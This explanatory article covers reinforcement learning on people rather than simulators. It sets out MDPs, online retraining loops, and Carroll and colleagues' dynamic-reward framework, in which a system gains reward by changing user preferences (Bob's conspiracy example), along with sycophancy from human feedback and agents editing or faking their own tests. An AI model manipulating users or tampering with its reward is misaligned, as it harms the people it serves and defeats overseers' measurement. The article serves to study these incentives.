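# Reinforcement learning in simulated environments and in use with people it influences

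## How reinforcement learning works, and what its usual test environments leave out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Researchers developed the method largely on games and simulators, which produced its most famous results, such as superhuman play at Go. Companies now apply it, or methods close to it, to video feeds, chatbots, coding assistants and health prompts, where the program's actions affect people. The rules of Go stay the same however many games a program plays, but watching a few thousand recommended clips may change a person's tastes, habits and beliefs. That same person's clicks and viewing time supply the program's score. The changes in people can also persist after engineers restore an earlier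 version of the program.

### The learning loop

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) explain the basic terms with a hypothetical video app. The app plays a clip as soon as the viewer opens it. Whether she watches to the end or swipes to skip, the program then has to choose the next clip.

The *environment* is everything that responds to the program's choices, which here includes the viewer. The *state* is the record of what she has watched and skipped. The *action* is the clip on the screen, the *reward* is the number of seconds she watches, and the *transition* is the move from one state to the next. The *policy* is the rule that turns a viewing record into a choice of clip. An engineer could write the policy by hand, such as "show the topic she most often finishes", but the viewer may tire of that topic, and the rule gives no way to find out what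 else she might like. With reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies only the reward and the general form of the policy. The program then shows clips, records how long the viewer watches, and adjusts the policy accordingly.

Researchers usually formalise this loop as a *Markov decision process*, which Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple:

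$$\langle S, A, P, r, \gamma \rangle$$

S is the set of possible states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for that action in that state. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

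The learner's objective is to find a policy π with the highest expected cumulative reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}\right]$$

where the expectation averages over everything that might happen under that policy. With γ at 0.9, a second of viewing on the tenth clip counts for about 0.39 of a second on the first. The *horizon* is the number of future steps that count in training. Discounting gives it no sharp edge, but 1/(1 − γ) is a fair rule of thumb: 10 steps at 0.9, 100 steps at 0.99. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the policy is *myopic*.

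A made-up example shows how the horizon affects a policy's choices. Suppose the viewer watches a cookery clip for 50 seconds if the previous clip was about something else, but for only 35 if it was also cookery, because she is a little bored. She watches any travel clip for 30 seconds. A myopic policy always shows cookery, since even a bored viewer watches it for longer than travel, and it settles at 35 seconds a clip. Alternating the two topics averages 40. Switching to travel right after a cookery clip loses 5 seconds now and gains 15 on the next clip, so it is better whenever γ is above one third. The longer horizon serves this viewer better. But giving weight to later rewards can also create an *influence incentive*, where a policy gets more reward by changing a person's tastes than by serving them as they are.

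Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2013), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, argued for this view of recommendation. They treated it as a series of decisions, each with long-term effects, whereas typical systems treated it as predicting what a user would like. More recent work takes the translation into reinforcement learning terms for granted. In *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025), the users are the environment, their past items make up the state, and their likes and dislikes are the reward.

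### What games and simulators grant the learner

Pole balancing is the classic small example. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, the learner pushes a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. It can earn +1 for every step without a failure, and the pole returns to vertical after each failure. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applied the method to Atari video games, using only raw screen pixels as input. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Robotics researchers built simulated arms and hands. The newest simulators are sandboxed computers where language models practice. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026)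 describes thousands of these sandboxes running in parallel.

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, traced this history through more than 2,000 publications. They split the Markov decision process into a task, which includes the reward, starting states, discount and horizon, and an environment, which includes the states, actions and transitions. They define the environment as the "immutable laws of the world" in which the learner operates. Elsewhere they allow that human feedback or a language model may determine the transitions, so "immutable" is stronger than their framework needs. The word does fit the classic environments, which have five features that the video app has only partly or not at all: free resets, rules that stay fixed whatever the learner does, as many trials as the computers can run, a reward the learner cannot alter, and nobody who suffers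 from its mistakes.

Resets are part of the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. *Gymnasium* (2024) documents a "reset" command, which puts the environment in an initial state, and a "step" command, which is the only way to move it forward, so the simulated world does not change between steps. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that most benchmarks rely on resets, either explicitly or because a game ends when the player dies, and that learning without them is hard even when the dynamics never change. That paper focuses on robots, which a person can at least carry back to where they started. The viewer's life goes on between clips, and whatever she has come to like or believe by the end of an evening is still there when she opens the app the next day. The company can delete her viewing history, but that resets only the app's record of her, not her tastes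 or beliefs.

AlphaZero knew the rules of its games perfectly from the start, and they stayed fixed even as its opponent, the program itself, kept improving. *Gymnasium*'s convention is to give an environment a new version number whenever its behaviour is modified, but an audience can change without any such notice. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news recommender that favours articles people click on. Its designers treat the supply of articles as a static part of the environment, but editors respond to the recommender by writing clickbait headlines. People who make clips for the video app have the same reason to adapt.

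In principle, the viewer also follows fixed, if complicated, rules, and P would never need to change if the state included her tastes and moods. But the app cannot observe these, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that variables a learner cannot observe often look to it like drifting rules or noise. Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that they still tend towards idealised, fully observable and stationary environments.

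A simulator can run millions of trials in hours. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go in 34 hours, or about 170 a second, and 44 million games of chess in nine hours. Dalton, Frosio and Garland (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation*, ran thousands of Atari games at once on a single graphics processor and generated up to 155 million frames an hour, roughly a month of play at the console's normal speed. A popular app also collects enormous amounts of data, but the data come from many people, and each viewer has only one history. The app cannot show her clip A, rewind, and show her clip B to see which she would have preferred. The outcomes that matter most may also take months to appear, and more computing power does not make them appear sooner.

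The usual test environments also assume that the learner can't change how its reward is computed. In chess, for example, no move alters what counts as checkmate. Sutton and Barto's chapter places the computation of the reward outside the learner by definition, because it defines the task and so the learner must not be able to change it at will. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the secure feedback assumption and note that standard simulators build it in. The assumption can fail even when no person is involved. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes language-model agents that run commands in the same place where their work is tested, and so can edit or fake the test. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the video app, the reward depends on how the viewer responds, so the system can change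 it by influencing the viewer. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that gets higher ratings by making its user dependent on addictive games, because the user's preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy.

Finally, a learner has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A simulated pole can fall over thousands of times without harming anyone. Stefan Riezler (2019) writes in *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that companies avoid exploration because it means showing users inferior outputs, so their logs contain little information about the options they never tried. An inferior output may be a dull clip, but it may also be a dieting video shown to someone recovering from an eating disorder. Gilbert and colleagues regard this trial and error as experimentation on human subjects, and observe that technology companies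 do not have to meet the ethical standards established for such experiments.

### Frozen, online and retrained systems

How much of this matters depends on where the learning happens. People often use "an AI that learns from its users" to mean any of three quite different arrangements.

In the simplest arrangement, engineers train a policy in simulation and then freeze it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a control policy entirely on simulated hands and cubes, with randomly varied physics, and then ran it on a real robot hand. The policy had a memory, and they found clear signs that it used this memory to adapt to the real hand during a trial. A frozen policy that chooses videos would likewise respond to each swipe and could still change the viewer's habits, but it could not use her reactions to update how it chooses videos for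 the next viewer. Many language models are in roughly this position. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the dominant approach as training on human annotations or in simulated environments, after which the model learns nothing from the tasks it meets in use.

A policy that trains *online* does learn from its users. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, trains its Tab feature this way. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or rejected suggestion is training data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Composer, the company's coding model. They collect billions of tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes) from people's sessions with the current version, convert the users' responses into rewards, update the model, test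 it and release the result. A full cycle takes about five hours. They train on real sessions because the person giving the instructions is hard to simulate faithfully, though they consider the rest of coding unusually easy to simulate.

Learning online does not by itself give a system a long horizon. The contextual bandit, a common method in targeted advertising, learns from each reaction but assumes that its current action does not affect the situations it will face later. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that such algorithms can still hack their reward but cannot plan a manipulation over many steps. In the cookery example, a bandit that treats each choice as separate would behave like the myopic policy.

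In the remaining arrangement, a company trains an ordinary predictive model, for example to predict which clip a viewer will finish, and uses its predictions to fill the feed. This does not look like reinforcement learning, but some days later the company trains a new version on what people watched in the meantime. People could only watch what the old version showed them, so each model affects the next one's training data.

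Nathan Lambert, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued in *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2021) that repeatedly retraining a model on the behaviour of people it influences amounts to a reinforcement learning loop, even if nobody designed it as one. His main example is a subscription business that wants fewer cancellations. It trains a model on the customers most likely to leave, and the model adjusts email subject lines, perhaps by adding emojis. Some of those customers stay, but some of the most loyal customers get annoyed and become more likely to cancel. Their behaviour enters the data for the next round of training. In this loop, the model is the policy, the subject line is the action, and cancellations are the signal used to update the model. Small effects can compound over many rounds. Lambert concludes that people who run such systems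 should know the problems that reinforcement learning researchers already know, such as unstable policies and the exploitation of narrow rewards.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), which founded the mathematical study of predictions that alter what they predict, draws the connection in the other direction, treating reinforcement learning as a special case of performative prediction. The two claims are compatible because both rest on the fact that the data a learner sees depend on which version of it is in use. The analogy does not establish whether repeated retraining eventually stabilizes.

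The analogy has limits, several of which Lambert states himself. In a textbook loop the policy updates after each round of experience, whereas a large company may retrain its model after hours, days or weeks, and a slower cycle gives a flawed model more time to affect the data used to train its successor. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Finally, engineers often do not give the model full control over the action, a point that Gilbert and colleagues, including Lambert, develop. A predictive model is trained for accuracy, and a designer decides how to turn its predictions into actions, which leaves room for someone to notice when things go wrong. The training objective also contains no future reward. A click predictor that is regularly retrained can push an audience in some direction over a year, but its training does not favour that direction because it would bring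 more clicks the next year.

That seems to be the weakest point in the argument, though people can partly make up for it. Companies choose between models with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions and compare the outcomes. If managers keep whichever version raises viewing time over three months, they are selecting for effects over three months, even if each model predicts only the next click. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL" and use it as part of their case for Reward Reports, written records of what a system optimises. Lambert repeats a story, which he warns is second-hand, that Facebook's engineers used to stop A/B tests early when the winner seemed obvious, and so fed their own hunches into later models.

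### What sets a person apart from other changing environments

Many environments change with no person in them. In a factory, motors wear out, pipes clog and pumps lose efficiency, and a learner controlling the factory has to cope with these changes. The viewer resembles a worn pump in some ways.

The learner can't observe everything that matters about her, just as it can't observe the wear inside a pump. The app's data doesn't include her *user state*, meaning the tastes, beliefs, moods and habits that decide how she responds. Such problems are usually modelled as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the learner receives only observations and has to infer the state behind them. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a case much like the cookery clips, with a user who enjoys two types of film but tires of either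 after too many in a row. The best policy would be obvious if the system could observe the user's satisfaction. A good policy is nearly impossible to find using only whether the user clicked on the last recommendation, so the system needs a longer history of what it showed and how the user responded. *RecSim NG* (2021), a toolkit for simulating recommender systems, includes a policy that estimates a user's hidden interests from the last 15 items consumed.

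Changes in the viewer also last. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) reports evidence that some aspects of users' hidden states evolve very slowly, so that a policy's influence can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, while the effect on behaviour at any one moment is small and noisy. By the rule of thumb above, γ would have to be 0.9999 for the horizon to reach even the lower figure. With γ at 0.99, the training objective gives practically no weight to effects that far off, although the viewer still changes.

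The viewer's state matters in itself, whereas a worn pump matters only for what it costs, and an engineer can replace it. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate this with Twitter, whose users presumably do not aim to spend as much time on the site as possible. They want it to add to their lives, and a policy can be optimal for the specified reward while doing little for that purpose.

The viewer also produces the reward. If a learner damages a pump, output drops and the learner's score drops with it. But a policy that alters the viewer may also alter the reactions that would have revealed the harm. Kumar and colleagues express this by adding a corruption function to the Markov decision process. The function distorts the user's true feedback depending on the state of the world, which includes the user's state of mind, and the learner receives only the distorted version. For their personal assistant,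 they define the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to idealised preferences, before any manipulation.

This makes the problem precise, but nobody can measure idealised preferences, and it is not always clear which changes should count as manipulation. In one scenario in *RecSim NG*, for example, a recommender gradually nudges users towards higher-quality topics, even though this lowers engagement for a while. Many people would welcome that change. Watch time alone may not distinguish a viewer who has grown to love documentaries from one who can no longer put the phone down.

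## Theory: why a learner can gain by changing the person it serves

Kumar and colleagues' corruption function is based on the assumption that the viewer has one true set of preferences, which her reactions reflect more or less accurately. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, instead let a person's preferences change, partly because of the system's actions. In their first example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may get more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by continually encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her when she first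 asked for help.

### A decision process with more than one reward function

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them and call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ (capital theta) is the set of user states the person could reach, and θ is any one of them. The authors say "cognitive state" and include whatever affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ comes with its own reward function R_θ. The transition function

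$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next state and the next user state together. Influence enters the model here: the action at time t helps to determine θ at time t + 1, so what the system does now can change how the person judges it later.

R_θ also scores things that happen while the person is in some other user state. Most people, for example, have views while sober about what should happen to them when they are drunk. The paper sets a modest standard for these scores, defining R_θ as whatever the best available method of learning preferences would return if applied to the person today. R_θ therefore includes biases, cravings and mistaken beliefs. The paper expresses doubt that any method could filter these out to find what a person really wants.

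A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ over the H steps of the horizon. Sometimes one policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ, so it is the best choice whichever θ is used to judge it. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*. Someone then has to decide, on grounds outside the mathematics, whether to use the judgment the person has now, will have later, or might have had.

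Putting θ into the state can restore a single reward function, but someone must first choose a rule for scoring whole histories. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once the rule is chosen, the conversion always works if the state also records the history. The most natural rule, which scores each step by the user state at that step, is a questionable choice.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one state, two user states and two actions. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but once he believes them he always wants to see them, even if he later stops believing. No policy satisfies both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

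| Who judges | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from a companion example, about a personal trainer, that the authors describe as mathematically identical.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. The first exposure meets natural Bob, who rates it −100. Every later one meets influenced Bob, who rates it +100. Over H steps, the two constant policies earn

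$$\text{always influence: } -100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2) \qquad \text{never influence: } 10H$$

With a horizon of two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. With three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and with ten they are 800 and 100. The two totals are equal at H = 20/9, or about 2.2, so influence earns more for every whole number of steps above two. Mixed plans do worse because each step of delay replaces a +100 with a +10, and after stopping early, the influenced Bob rates the inaction at −100. A table in the paper's appendix lists influence as optimal in this example at every horizon, but that doesn't fit, because with one step influence loses 100. In the discounted version from the previous section, influence earns more whenever γ is above 0.55.

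The policy gives up some reward once to change the person who judges it, then earns more reward from that person's changed judgments for the rest of the horizon. No one in this example intended to spread conspiracy theories.

The companion example uses the same numbers with a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she resents while tired and welcomes once she has some energy. Many readers who want the system to leave Bob alone will want the trainer to get Diana moving, or at least will hesitate. Yet any formula based only on states, actions and scores must give the same answer in both cases. The DR-MDP leaves out whatever distinguishes them, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could put everything of that kind into the scores.

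### Whose judgment do training methods use?

Developers who train a system on people's reactions settle this question whether or not they think about it. Carroll and colleagues compare two common answers:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

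U_RT is *real-time reward*, the sum of each step's score under the preferences the person has at that step. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning use a reward close to this, since a click at step 50 reflects the viewer's preferences at that step, even if they have changed since the start. This is also the sum that was higher when the system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

One defense of influencing Bob is that he may be better off with his conspiracy theories, since he gets so much out of them once influenced. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up the points treats 100 from influenced Bob as equal to 100 from natural Bob, and philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can compare different selves in that way. Natural Bob also cannot protect himself by giving lower ratings. He could rate the first exposure at −10,000 to account for all the years that will follow,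 but influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in reply, and each could keep adjusting his ratings without limit.

Another example is more damaging because no version of the person approves of being influenced. In her initial state, she gives the system 5 points per step for leaving her alone and 0 for influencing her. Once influenced, she gives 25 and 20, so she still prefers to be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points, while influencing her for nine steps and stopping at the last earns 185, because she scores both actions higher once influenced.

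U_IR, or *initial reward*, scores everything by the preferences the person had at the start. Developers approximate it when they learn a model of someone's preferences and then train a policy against that fixed model. This can keep a person from changing for the better, although it looks safer because the policy gets no credit for pleasing a changed person. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences, the trained chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the best policy keeps him one, and if he drifts out of it by chance, the policy draws him back. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask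 for more of the same.

Initial reward can even favour changing people. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he knows it may not make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates it and rates each further step at −10. A policy trained on his initial ambition makes him become a poet and remain one. His later misery can be made arbitrarily large by changing the numbers.

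Real training methods match these formulas only loosely. The match assumes, among other things, that the system can infer the user's state from what it observes and that different people change in the same ways. Where those assumptions fail, the reward is an unplanned mixture of many people's judgments from many moments. The authors see no reason to expect this mixture to be safer.

### Long and short horizons

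We can only say that a system influenced someone if we know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with an *inaction policy*, which does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths her user state might take, compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This definition is deliberately broad and includes side effects. For example, an objective that rewarded a policy only for acting at random would create an influence incentive if random actions happened to shift people's tastes.

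Their theorem concerns real-time reward in a simple class of cases, with finitely many states, two user states and no randomness. One particular action moves the person from the initial user state to the other, with no way back. Suppose some policy earns an average reward per step after the change that is more than ε higher than any policy can earn without it. Then, for a long enough horizon, every optimal policy makes the change.

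The proof generalizes the arithmetic in Bob's example. The influencing policy takes a fixed number of steps to reach the point of influence, and the reward it loses on the way is also fixed, however large. From then on it gains more than ε per step on its rivals, on average, so its lead over h steps exceeds εh once h is large enough. Because there are finitely many rival policies, some horizon is long enough for it to beat them all. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system leaves him alone, but the same calculation works for him.

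The condition requires only that the person could enter some lasting user state in which she gives more reward on average. For a video app rewarded for viewing time, a habit of late-night scrolling might be such a state.

Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people. If a form of influence takes ten steps to carry out, a system trained with a five-step horizon can't complete it during training. Other forms can be completed within the horizon, but too few steps remain to make up for the reward lost in carrying them out, as with Bob when the horizon is two steps.

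But a short horizon can also create an incentive to influence the user, because it leaves out harmful effects that come later. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline brings more reward than ordinary news on the day, but it disillusions the user with the recommendations, which lowers the reward from everything shown afterwards. A myopic policy chooses clickbait, while a policy with a longer horizon waits until the final step, when there is no later reward to lose. Carroll and colleagues note that reducing clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They add that this remedy could go wrong, because a horizon long enough to make clickbait unprofitable may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make users addicted.

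Even for a single kind of influence, lengthening the horizon can first create an incentive to influence and then remove it. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, earns 9 on the third, and then earns one point less on each step than on the step before. Influence earns more in total than doing nothing only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive and might conclude that there was none in between.

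It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Unlike the click predictor in the previous section, whose training contains no future reward, some recommenders predict a longer-term quantity, such as how long the whole session will last if the app shows a given clip now, and show the clip with the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube optimised session watch time in this way in 2016. The system chooses one clip at a time, without planning later ones. But retraining the model on the sessions that followed estimates the value of the current policy, and choosing clips by the new predictions improves on that policy. Alternating these two steps is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that is best for the long-term quantity. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective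 horizon of such a system is the longest one in the metrics it predicts. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that audiences change for other reasons, and that platforms filter and reorder the results, all of which may weaken the effect.

### Eight objectives and their failures

No choice of horizon removes every influence incentive, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the two above, to see whether any of them does.

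| Objective | Who scores the policy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Favours moving her into a user state that gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores everyone she was before the influence worked |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Locks in her first preferences, and may still change her, as with Derek |
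| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with a ban on altering how her user state develops | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Chooses clickbait, and makes for a less capable system |
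| Privileged reward | One user state that the designer picks as the right one | Somebody has to pick it, and the policy may still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable user state, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward leaves the most room for influence. With a horizon of one step, converting Bob earns 100, because he judges the conversion after becoming a believer, while leaving him alone earns 10. The paper likens this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. On this view, we should expect *sycophancy*, which means flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy. The paper acknowledges that the comparison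 is imperfect, because it treats each further piece of text as a small change in the reader's preferences.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is the paper's own proposal. It permits influence only if every person the user might become would prefer it to having no system at all. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that no other can beat for some user states without doing worse for others. The paper's example of success is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to staying stuck, so the system may encourage one. The rule permits no influence on Bob. Natural Bob's veto is enough to rule it out, although the believer he might become also has a veto.

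Carroll and colleagues also labelled the behaviour that each objective produced in their examples as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and they invite readers to disagree. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD serve Bob, Derek and the reader of clickbait well, in each case by doing exactly what the inaction policy would do, but they also leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes ParetoUD in some setting, the developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

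They doubt that a definitive notion of optimal behaviour exists when preferences change, but they are not pessimistic. People help friends and children whose wishes change, mostly in acceptable ways, without a theory of how to do it.

### When influence counts as manipulation

An influence incentive alone is not a fault in a system, since Diana's trainer has one just as Bob's feed does. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine what else would make the influence manipulation, particularly when no designer intended any. They find that existing definitions depend on four criteria, each with its own difficulties, and they do not settle on a definition themselves.

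An *incentive* exists if the behaviour raises the system's reward in training. A system may never learn a behaviour that it has an incentive for, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits without an incentive by imitating text from the internet. *Intent* requires that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves its objective, which does not imply that the system is conscious. This requirement distinguishes a reliable pattern from an accident, such as a harmful recommendation that a system makes once while exploring. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm*, on one account, means that the person would have been better off on balance without the action.

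A maths teacher meets half of these criteria, because she has reasons to change what her pupils believe and enjoy and plans her lessons to do it. But she does so openly and for their benefit, and few people would call it manipulation. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would class as manipulative a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more, even though such a program has to influence students to be useful.

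The incentive and intent behind an advertisement are again plain, since anyone who reads a billboard knows that somebody wants to sell something. Graphic warnings about smoking work on people's fears and may tell them nothing new, yet they aren't clearly manipulation either. Personalised advertising is harder to classify, because a viewer may know that she is looking at an advertisement without knowing that a system chose its wording and timing based on a profile of her weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But they can't say in general how much has to be hidden.

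A feed is almost the teacher's opposite. Its incentive is easy to show in theory, as with the DR-MDP. Covertness is nearly automatic, because users rarely understand how a feed works and its engineers don't fully understand it either. Intent is harder to establish. One proposed test checks whether the action was at least as good as the alternatives according to the system's own model of the world, but many learned systems have no such model that anyone can read. Another test changes the circumstances and checks whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Harm has to be judged against a baseline, and it is unclear which one to use. Proposed baselines include a random feed, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender, and no platform at all. Even with an agreed baseline, people would argue over whether a shift in someone's politics had harmed her.

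Whether the feed is manipulative or merely influential depends on questions that nobody has answered yet. A designer who wants to reduce the risk does not need to wait for the answers, because changing the incentives or telling users more about how the system works may help under any of the definitions.

### People who want to be changed

People sometimes want their own tastes to change, as when someone takes up an instrument or asks an app to get her reading more. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that technical remedies have overlooked such people. One earlier proposal penalises a recommender for shifting preferences in ways that random recommendations would not. This penalty would discourage welcome shifts as well as unwelcome ones, and Ashton and Franklin say that causal analysis alone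 can't tell them apart. They propose learning people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences.

People sometimes wish their preferences were different. With a guilty pleasure, a person enjoys a film and wishes she didn't. Other people dislike exercise and wish they liked it, and one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that use them. A recommender that gradually got this author to like mushrooms would be changing a preference with the author's approval. People also care about how their preferences change. They tend to approve of changes they begin themselves, through study or experience, and to resent changes that someone else imposes. For that reason, Ashton and Franklin do not require the influence to be covert. In their view, a person can know exactly how a system is influencing her and still be its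 victim if she never gave permission.

They suggest that a recommender could ask for that permission in advance, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. A user who learns that the system thinks she loves 1970s musicals can say whether she does or whether it is relying on one unusual week of viewing.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that a system required to respect meta-preferences could gain by changing those too, and would then have permission to change the person's other preferences. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a serious illness can change even that. They say it is an open question how easily a recommender could change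 meta-preferences. Asking for consent in advance also assumes that the system can predict how each recommendation will affect a person, which requires far more than predicting whether she will click.

The timing of the question also matters. Carroll and colleagues, discussing recommenders, suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and that a platform could ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking in advance has the same weakness as initial reward, because it holds people to what they wanted before they knew better. Asking afterwards has the same weakness as final reward, since influenced Bob will say that he is delighted. Using both questions at least reveals when the answers disagree, but someone still has to resolve the disagreement. Platforms have their own interest in the answer, because many users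 might ask for less of the product. There are also meta-preferences that a system should perhaps not serve. For example, a person with an eating disorder may sincerely wish to want food less.

The DR-MDP can't directly express any of this. Its reward functions score what the system does, not the person's change from one user state to another. Natural Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories, but he can't separately object to becoming someone who enjoys them. Carroll and colleagues list this as one limitation of their formalism and suggest extending it.

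### From an incentive to an effect

A proof that an incentive exists describes optimal policies, which training may not find. Carroll and colleagues give the usual reasons in their 2023 paper: too little data, too little training, a model with too little capacity, or a learning process that settles on a strategy that is better than similar strategies but not the best overall. Bob's example illustrates the last of these. A learner that tries influence once and then goes back to doing nothing gets −100 for the attempt and another −100 for stopping, compared with +20 for leaving him alone throughout. If it always stops in the end, it has to persist for four steps before influencing him beats inaction. A learner that can tell which user state Bob is in might piece the strategy together from separate attempts, but one that sees only his reactions could easily conclude that conspiracy theories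 are the worst thing it can show him.

The model also assumes how the person will respond. Bob is certain to change completely after one exposure, and he then gives 100 points a step without losing interest. Carroll and colleagues chose plausible scores, but the examples can prove only that a failure can happen, which is how they use them. The theorem's condition is that the system can reach a user state that yields more reward, and only evidence about real people can show whether an audience meets it. If a system's outputs barely affect anyone, trying to change people may lose more reward than it gains, which would remove the incentive. Even when influence increases reward, the change that increases it most may be small.

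Existing feeds provide at most weak evidence that recommender systems have learned to exploit angry posts and clickbait for engagement. Companies have had to push such material down their rankings, which Carroll and colleagues take as some evidence of this learning, but publishers who chase clicks and users who share whatever annoys them could also fill a feed with it.

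## Theory: what happens when a system is retrained on users it has changed

In Bob's example, the policy was chosen with full knowledge of how he would change. In ordinary retraining, a company lacks that knowledge and fits each new version as though people will keep responding as they did to the last one. People then adjust to the new version, so retraining may never settle on one policy, or it may settle on one that earns less than another would.

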